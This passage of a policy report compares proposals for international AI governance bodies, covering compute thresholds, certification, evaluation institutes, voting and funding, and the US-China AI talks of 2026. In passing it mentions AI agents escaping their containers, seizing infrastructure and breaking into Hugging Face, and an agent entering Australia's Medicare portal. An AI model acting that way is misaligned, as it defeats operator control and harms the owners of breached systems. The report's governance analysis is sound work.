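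| Evidence | Inspectors, chip tracking, intelligence | Published laws, cloud data, developers' reports | The institutes' own tests | Company documents, later data-centre audits | Whatever each body collects |
| Penalties | Sanctions, then action to disrupt a project | Loss of certification and of AI trade | Governments pause the model | No advanced chips | Mostly reputation |
| Time to create | Years, in stages | Months, by Trager's estimate | Months for a small office; years for a treaty | Years or decades for the full version | Partly exists |

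### An agency with inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft, with a full treaty text and commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if built with today's methods. The treaty would halt the most advanced AI development, which goes far beyond shared reporting, but a halt also requires a compute rule and someone to interpret it.

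The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so Tarn's run of 8 × 10²⁵ would be 80 times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not easily break the ban. It would pass the 10²² threshold for approval in about a week, though, probably without inspectors ever knowing.

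An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A permanent Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to technical definitions. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. Its director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once, unless the Council recalled them. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval.

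The Technical Body would soon face questions about what counts as a training run. The draft defines one as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Using an older model to write practice problems changes no parameters, so Tarn's disputed 44 days would probably not count. The Technical Body could propose a wider definition, but either Washington or Beijing could block it.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these costs, and that delay makes monitoring harder. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the limit three years from now would match one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, so the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in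 stages.

Critics doubt that the nuclear model fits AI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* objects that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". That is true, but the draft's inspectors would mostly look at chips and training code rather than models. An essay in Fortune (2026) makes a stronger point, that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world. The essay proposes finance as a model instead.

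### A standards body that reviews governments

Trager's proposal, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, also starts from finance. He opens with a cyberattack from the spring, in which, by his account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their containers, took over part of the company's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models. He sees little hope that China and the United States will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI, so he looks for something they could accept without one. It would work as follows:

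1. Governments create the body through a summit or ministerial declaration, as the G7 created FATF, the money-laundering body.
2. Members adopt safety standards together. These could ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside evaluations. AI that develops its own successors with little human involvement would need strict oversight and a way to stop it.
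3. Each member writes the standards into its own law and applies them to its companies.
4. The body certifies the states that meet the standards and names those that do not.
5. Members trade AI technology only with states that qualify. The limits resemble those in the 2023 certification plan, and could also cover exports of cloud computing and the most capable models.

The new body would get data from the firms that supply computing power to frontier developers, and leading developers would share information under separate agreements. The body would not require companies to accept international inspectors, whereas Trager and colleagues had allowed for inspections at a government's request.

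The attraction of this body is that Trager thinks governments could build it within months. He points out that FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Laws are public, so staff could read US statutes and executive orders to check whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. Trager expects China and the United States to join, particularly if their trading partners do.

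But laws and cloud data would reveal almost nothing about whether Tarn had tested its model properly. The estimate of months is also more realistic for the declaration than for the laws that follow it. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, and the body would have little to certify until members pass similar laws.

Under this design, members could quickly settle questions of interpretation, such as whether practice problems count, by adopting a note to the standard, as FATF does. Each member would then apply the note through its own regulator. But FATF works by consensus, so a body that copied it exactly would let the government with the most to lose from an interpretation delay it.

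### Institutes with the power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals, which suggested compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. It proposes that national AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute. The institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

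This treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, is conditional: it would stop a model only if the institutes find a problem or the developer fails to convince them. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institutes also have trained staff and working relationships that a new agency would take years to build.

Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run its most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. For most frontier models outside China, those results would come from the American government's tests of American companies' models.

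A secretariat for the institutes could reduce that problem without replacing them. If Arden's government passed Tarn's model at 44% and Birch's government failed it at 56%, the secretariat could pick a third team to repeat the test under agreed settings. It could also keep a record of past rulings to help settle later disputes. The secretariat would need only a small office and the members' consent, but the power to pause a model would still need a treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues say must include the United States and China.

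### Allies first

Belfield's agency would probably begin without China, because of China's rivalry with the United States, its objections to export controls, and fears of espionage. Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to states the agency had not found compliant, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material.

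The best argument for this design is that few companies make the equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, while the controlled nuclear goods Belfield compares them with have 6 to 59 manufacturers. A chip registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state could not stockpile enough to ignore the agency for long. An excluded state could gain access by accepting the agency's safeguards.

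Belfield also warns that excluded states would smuggle chips or develop their own, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent rules written by others. Ho and colleagues add that clubs reach decisions more easily but may struggle to enlist other countries later.

Countries could also form a club as buyers of AI. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want a common agenda ready for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. By late October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call for an international agency, up from 22 at its launch. Like any rule based on the place of sale,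 this one would not bind a developer that kept its best model in-house.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposes coordination within a smaller group before a global agreement. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes his three steps as outside evaluators embedded in companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally global coordination.

### Several bodies at once

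Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect none of these bodies to govern AI alone. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, development banks and coalitions of cities. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI … before it’s too late* outlines a smaller version for AI, with a scientific body, monitoring similar to that used in arms control, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board".

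Klein and Patrick give three reasons to prefer this. AI raises several problems at once, and different institutions can specialise. Governments can form different groups for different subjects, so a dispute over military AI need not stop work on test methods. Cooperation can also begin with non-binding texts, before anyone negotiates a treaty. Klein and Patrick also name two drawbacks. Separate institutions can leave gaps and duplicate work, and they can end up competing as dissatisfied governments turn to rival bodies.

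The drawbacks matter more for shared interpretation. If the Network decided that practice problems count as training compute and WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai, decided they did not, no one could settle the disagreement, and a developer would cite whichever ruling suited it. One specialised interpreter could still work inside a regime complex if the other bodies agreed to follow its readings on compute and testing and kept control of everything else.

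### Votes and seats

Whatever the design, a body's independence depends on its voting rules. Little would work without the United States and China, so the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues gives both a veto. Each could then use that veto to block findings against its own developers.

Weighted votes are another option. SCSP, an American think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, would give votes to both states and companies, with states together holding twice as many as companies. Each state's share would depend on how many qualifying AI companies it has, with a minimum of one vote. Suppose the only non-state members were ten companies with one vote each, six of them American, three Chinese and one French. The American government would get 12 votes, the Chinese 6 and the French 2, so the American government and its companies could together cast 18 of the 30 votes.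 This rule reflects power over AI fairly well, but it gives the regulated companies a third of the votes on their own regulation.

Older bodies avoid both problems through compromise. The IAEA's outgoing board designates 13 of the next board's 35 members, chiefly the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and all the members elect the other 22 by region. The International Seabed Authority's council votes in groups that represent different interests. Many decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any one group can block them. An AI body could have one group for states with frontier developers, one for chip suppliers, one for hosts of large data centres and one for everyone else. If the developers' group contained the United States, China, Britain and France, it could block a ruling only if three of the four objected, so neither the United States nor China could do so alone.

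States without frontier developers have good reasons to want a seat. Their hospitals and ministries use the models, and Australia's experience in June shows that a foreign model can break into a government system. *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, an essay in *Perfil* by an official who presented the OECD's AI principles to the G20 in 2019, criticizes the 46-country Global Partnership on AI for requiring new members to endorse those principles even if they had no say in them. Governments that feel shut out can now turn to WAICO. Ho and colleagues suggest a more positive incentive, a publicly backed partnership that would give members access to advanced AI, although they warn that spreading powerful models could also make misuse easier.

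### Money and staff

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the members of the Executive Council would fund the agency, so at first the United States and China would pay for everything and either could threaten to stop. A body that used the UN's regular budget scale would have more funders but would still depend on these two for over two-fifths of its income, because the current scale assigns 22% to the United States and about 20% to China.

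A small levy on AI chips would spread the cost. A rate of 0.05% on annual sales of $200 billion would raise $100 million, somewhat more than the budget of the OPCW, the chemical weapons body. Buyers would have to pay, so no company could cut its contribution because it disliked a test result. Governments would still have to collect the money, and the country where most sellers are based could refuse.

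Hiring may be the harder problem. A mid-career specialist at a UN agency earns around $150,000 a year, tax-free, while leading AI companies advertised research jobs in 2025 at $300,000 to more than $500,000 before shares. Paying 100 evaluators $500,000 each instead of $150,000 would cost another $35 million a year, over a third of the OPCW's budget. Britain's AI Security Institute has used a special allowance to offer its most senior technical staff around £145,000, which is still less than the companies pay. Governments could lend staff from their own institutes, but those people would expect to return home and might hesitate to contradict the government that employs them. Companies could also lend staff, but their conflict of interest would be worse.

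The body would therefore need strict rules about who tests whom. It could bar evaluators from any case involving a company they own shares in or have worked for in the past two years, and make them wait a year before joining a developer they have tested. The body, not the developer, should choose the evaluators, and developers should pay a standard fee into a common fund. These rules would further shrink an already small pool of candidates, since many of the best have worked at the companies they would be testing.

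### Appeals and end dates

A developer or government should be able to challenge a finding against it, through a process that depends on the type of dispute. A second team can repeat a test or recalculate a compute total within weeks. A disagreement about what a rule means needs a panel that did not write the original ruling. Scher and colleagues' draft includes a process for disputes between states, partly to prevent unnecessary "Protective Actions" by one member against another.

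Whether a pause stays in force during an appeal may matter as much as the verdict. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models lead Chinese ones by around seven months. If a pause stayed in force for a 90-day appeal, an American developer that won would still have lost three of those months. If the appeal lifted the pause, a developer could release the model before the ruling. A sensible rule might keep the pause in cases about dangerous abilities and lift it in cases about late paperwork.

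Governments may also join more readily if they know how they can leave. Finke studied the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties and recommends that an agreement to limit AI training run for a fixed first period. An organisation created at the start would then set out when development could safely proceed. He would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took roughly that long, so members could react if an outsider began to catch up. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a study he cites require longer notice.

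Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing for a surge. This is a serious problem for a limit on training but a minor one for a body that collects reports and interprets tests, because developers would not be holding back any work under it. A reporting body could reasonably start with a five-year mandate that ends unless members renew it.

### The charge of capture

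Critics of an AI body fear that the companies it regulates would control it. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, accepts that the risks deserve attention but suspects that market leaders also want rules that keep latecomers out. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, from a newsletter hostile to the idea, cites a letter in which more than 1,200 AI company employees asked Washington to back an international effort to pace development. The newsletter predicts that the signatories would staff the resulting committee.

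The concern about industry influence is fair, and it also applies to the research. The 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues had several contributors who worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Their employers' interests do not make the arguments wrong, but outsiders should have a large part in turning those arguments into rules.

How much a rule favours incumbents depends on its form. A reporting duty that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP falls on the largest developers and leaves small ones alone, although a newcomer that reaches the threshold pays the same fixed costs from a smaller income. California partly addresses this by applying its heaviest duties only to developers above a revenue threshold. A cap on training can preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it takes effect. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that a slowdown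 binding China would do this by freezing the race while the Americans still lead.

Several of the proposals include safeguards against undue influence. Scholefield and colleagues would have public bodies run the most sensitive tests, because developers have an incentive to overlook dangers in their own products. They also would not exempt an international research institute from the rules, which would keep the regulator's allies from becoming a privileged developer. Ho and colleagues want a buffer between scientific experts and the policymakers who act on their findings. Publishing the reasons for each ruling and a list of staff interests would also let outsiders check the body's work.

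Capture by a great power is harder to prevent, because the body needs the great powers' cooperation. Pyzyk (2026) writes in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* that the US government controlled the internet's master list of names and numbers for about three decades and rarely misused that control. In the early 2000s, however, the Bush administration blocked a domain for pornographic sites. That one intervention gave Russia and China an argument for moving internet governance away from the United States, which handed control to an international community of governments, companies and other users in 2016. An AI body that began under American or joint American and Chinese control could set a date for a similar handover in its founding text, while the founders still need other countries to join.

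### Starting before a treaty

Governments can hire staff before a treaty takes effect. States that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 set up a provisional secretariat, which trained inspectors and wrote procedures before the treaty came into force four years later. A provisional secretariat for AI could take the Network's test protocols, draft a common compute form and list the questions that governments answer differently. Private money might pay for the first stage, as the title of *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* proposes. A charity can move faster than a parliament, but relying on donors with AI fortunes would revive the charge that the industry has captured the institution, so governments should probably take over the costs within a year or two.

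The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how much an interim body can do, and for how long. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify; India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

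The signatories created a preparatory commission in Vienna within two months of the treaty's opening for signature, and it has operated ever since. It has built more than 300 of a planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detect shock waves in the ground, oceans and air and radioactive particles in the atmosphere. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton. The United States has paid about a fifth of the commission's budget but has never ratified the treaty.

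The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization sends its data to member states, which judge for themselves whether an explosion was a nuclear test. It cannot inspect a suspected site until the treaty enters into force. Its sensors work from a distance, so they could record North Korea's tests without North Korea's help. An interim AI body, by contrast, would need access to electricity meters and chip records on other people's property. It could register chips, compare compute reports and run joint tests in the states that invited it, but it would learn much less about other states.

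## Would the United States and China take part?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a shared rule that neither government accepted would not cover most of the models it was meant for. The two governments talked about AI risks at all three of their summits in 2026, but neither has agreed to let an outside body interpret AI rules for it.

### Washington's position

On 26 September, just after Xi Jinping's state visit, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put its lead over China at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said in Shenzhen in November that "we have to watch it". ("SI" is short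 for "super intelligence", the term he prefers to AI.)

His administration favours non-binding arrangements, such as its voluntary hacking tests and its September accord with six companies. On 2 September the G20's innovation ministers issued a consensus statement covering standards, investment and intellectual property, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). China was represented.

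The United States is also a founding member of the Network and did much of the work on its test guidance, so Washington is willing to develop common methods. But it has avoided any arrangement that would let others rule that an American developer had failed a test.

The US position could change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes, and VOA quotes Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants an urgent pause in advanced development. But Trump has two more years in office, and a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. A body set up without a treaty, like the Financial Action Task Force, would avoid that vote, though a later president could leave it just as easily.

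### Beijing's position

China has called for an international AI institution for longer than most countries. In October 2023 its Global AI Governance Initiative supported UN talks on creating one. Two years later Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules and make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. That organisation has no known power to carry out inspections or rule on disputes, and China did not sign the Call for Control when it launched in September.

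Chinese officials object most to groups that exclude China. On 16 November, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. According to China News Service, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed "small circles".

When Chinese officials call for openness, they usually mean sharing the technology with poorer countries, not giving outside evaluators access. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can test those without permission. For closed models and training records, Chinese law favours disclosure to domestic regulators over disclosure abroad. Since August 2023, regulators have been able to make providers of public AI services explain their training data and algorithms. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations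 in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An international inspectorate is arguably neither a court nor a law enforcement agency, but a ministry could still cite that law to refuse its requests.

### The talks of 2026

| Date | What happened | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Trump visits Beijing, and the two sides agree to hold an AI dialogue | China, on 19 May |
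| September | First AI dialogue, during trade talks in the United States | China, on 24 September |
| 26 September | Agreement on an AI incident channel and another dialogue in November | Both, in written statements |
| 19 November | Xi and Trump discuss AI in Shenzhen | China in writing; Trump in remarks |
| 20 November | Trump announces "joint guardrails"; his treasury secretary describes an understanding on military AI | American officials, in remarks |
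| 27 November | Second dialogue due | Neither appears to have published a result by early December |

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue started inside the trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. This arrangement gives the talks senior attention but ties them to a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

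The September agreement is the firmest result. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

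The Shenzhen "guardrails" are much less certain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) used the phrase "minimum guardrails" on the day of the meeting. The next day, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" but gave no content or timetable, according to an NPR report in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no guardrails, but it reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. CNA reported on 20 November that the White House had not released its own account. On this evidence, the two leaders discussed writing some rules, and only Trump has called that an agreement.

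Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no written statement of this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which did appear in an official readout.

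None of this touches compute reports, a common evaluation standard or a way to settle disagreements.

### What would count as an incident?

Even the hotline needs someone to decide what counts as an "incident", because neither government has published a definition. Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* have different expectations. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

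Suppose the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in June had entered a Chinese health portal instead. Washington would have had to call Beijing under Triolo's reading, but not under Chan's, because the agent did little damage. If Washington didn't call and Beijing found the intrusion itself, Beijing might suspect an attack that Washington had chosen to hide.

Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and then technical staff to run the channel. The United States has state laws and voluntary promises, so the US officials running the channel might know less about serious incidents than the companies do.

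Some people on the Chinese side appear to want detailed rules. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account associated with China's state broadcaster, draws on people close to the negotiations. It lists a shared definition of "major risk", the scope and deadlines of notifications, and consequences for a side that fails to notify as topics for the November talks. Agreement on these points would give the two governments rules to interpret and enforce. However, the account does not set policy, and Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

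### Would either accept an outside ruling?

The record suggests that neither country would take part when the stakes are high. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. The United States later disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals court. China refused to take part in the Philippines' arbitration case over the South China Sea and rejected the ruling in 2016. AI may matter more to both countries than any of these disputes. Trump said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", and a government that believes this has little reason to let a foreign panel delay its best model. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026), thinks Washington wants to manage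 risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

The United States and China have both accepted inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The American law permitting these inspections lets the president refuse any that might threaten national security, and it requires chemical samples to be analyzed in the country. An AI body could probably get access on similar terms long before it got unrestricted access, and even limited access would give it more evidence than is available now.

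A serious accident could make both governments more willing to take part. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency took five months to adopt a convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. The United States and China both joined. The members gave up precision for speed, since the duty to notify applies to releases that could be of "radiological safety significance" to another state, and the convention doesn't define that phrase. This summer's AI incidents did far less damage and have led only to a promise of a channel.

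Fear of each other could also lead the United States and China to take part. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government could assure the other that an AI intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A neutral office that had already examined the model's logs could help. But those logs might also reveal how the model works, and governments guard such secrets more closely when they fear each other.

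Pressure from trading partners works better on companies than on governments. Most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, although Meta refused. They accepted the European Commission's interpretation of European law because they want to sell in Europe. Trager's proposal assumes that such pressure would move Washington and Beijing too. Both governments are using their own economic leverage in other disputes, mainly over chips, rare earths and tariffs. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the latest chip curbs in the same week as the summit.

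### A body without either

If both stayed out, the remaining countries would still control much of what AI depends on.

| What they control | Main holders | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, the only commercial supplier | The machines contain American technology, so Washington also has a say over exports |
| The most advanced processors | TSMC in Taiwan | Taiwan depends on American arms and is not a UN member |
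| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | The American company Micron makes it too |
| Chip materials | Japan | Customers hold stocks, and a ban would hurt Japanese suppliers at once |
| Customers | The EU, Japan, India and others | The rule reaches only models sold there |

A threat to withhold chips from the United States would not be credible, because American companies design most AI chips and the governments in the table rely on Washington for their defence. The same threat would add little to the limits China already faces on buying chips. Taiwan could join as an economy, as it did at the World Trade Organization, but Beijing might treat that as a reason never to join.

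Member countries would do better to use access to their markets as leverage. Suppose Tarn, an AI company, earns $20 billion a year, 30% of it in member countries, and a new model would raise its sales by a quarter. If members require a test that takes 30 days, the delay costs Tarn about $123 million in those countries, or about $411 million if it holds the model back everywhere. Leaving those countries would cost it $6 billion a year in sales. Tarn would take the test unless its government ordered it not to or threatened the members with tariffs, and either is possible.

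The body could also give all its members' regulators a single interpretation of the rules, so that Tarn would not face thirty different ones. It could test published Chinese models, but it could not check compute reports from data centres in the United States or China, or see models kept for internal use. Members host some American data centres, but Trump said on 20 November that his government would not let companies build them abroad. If he does this, the body will have fewer places to inspect.

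### A commission of two

A permanent body for interpreting the standards could have as few as two members. The United States and the Soviet Union created a two-member body for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Under Article XIII, their Standing Consultative Commission considered compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and its own staff. They met privately in Geneva at least twice a year and could send each other questions between sessions. The commission had no neutral officials and took no votes, so it could settle a question only if both governments agreed.

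It settled a good deal in its first decade:

- **Hidden silos.** In 1973 American satellites spotted new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design. Moscow said that they were launch-control posts, not extra missiles, and by 1977 Washington had enough evidence to agree.
- **Covered silos.** Moscow complained that shelters over American silos blocked its satellites' view. The Americans eventually cut the shelters' size by about half.
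- **Radar tests.** The treaty banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" without saying exactly what that meant. Americans had seen a Soviet air-defence radar operating during missile flights. They raised it in 1975, the activity soon stopped, and in 1978 the commission agreed on a definition.

The process in the radar case is close to what an AI rule would need. One side noticed unusual activity, the other explained it without having to admit a violation, and the commission then clarified the text for future cases.

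The US-Soviet commission set up under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty failed to resolve a dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites found in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one stood hundreds of kilometres inland and faced across Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty permitted radars of that kind anywhere. The two sides agreed on where the radar was but not on its purpose, which could not be determined from the unfinished building. Nobody on the commission could order a visit or ask an outside expert.

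Politics made the dispute worse. In 1985 Washington announced a looser interpretation of the treaty that would have allowed more tests of space-based defences, while Moscow complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain, and the Krasnoyarsk radar became something to bargain with. In October 1989, more than six years after the radar was discovered, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty. Moscow had known what it was building, so the commission had been asked to resolve an ambiguity that Moscow had invented.

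An American–Chinese commission could start with the incident channel, deciding which events require a call and how soon, and keeping a private record of past cases. It would lack one of the old commission's main advantages, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show which model is being trained there. It would also need protection from disputes elsewhere in the relationship. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

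Moscow avoided answering publicly for its radar at Krasnoyarsk for six years. To prevent a similar delay, the United States and China could agree before any dispute on the evidence that would decide it, such as logs that each must keep for a year. If one government did not answer the other within 90 days, the other could also have the right to ask a panel of scientists from other countries for a published opinion. The opinion would not be binding, but the accused government would have to respond to it publicly.
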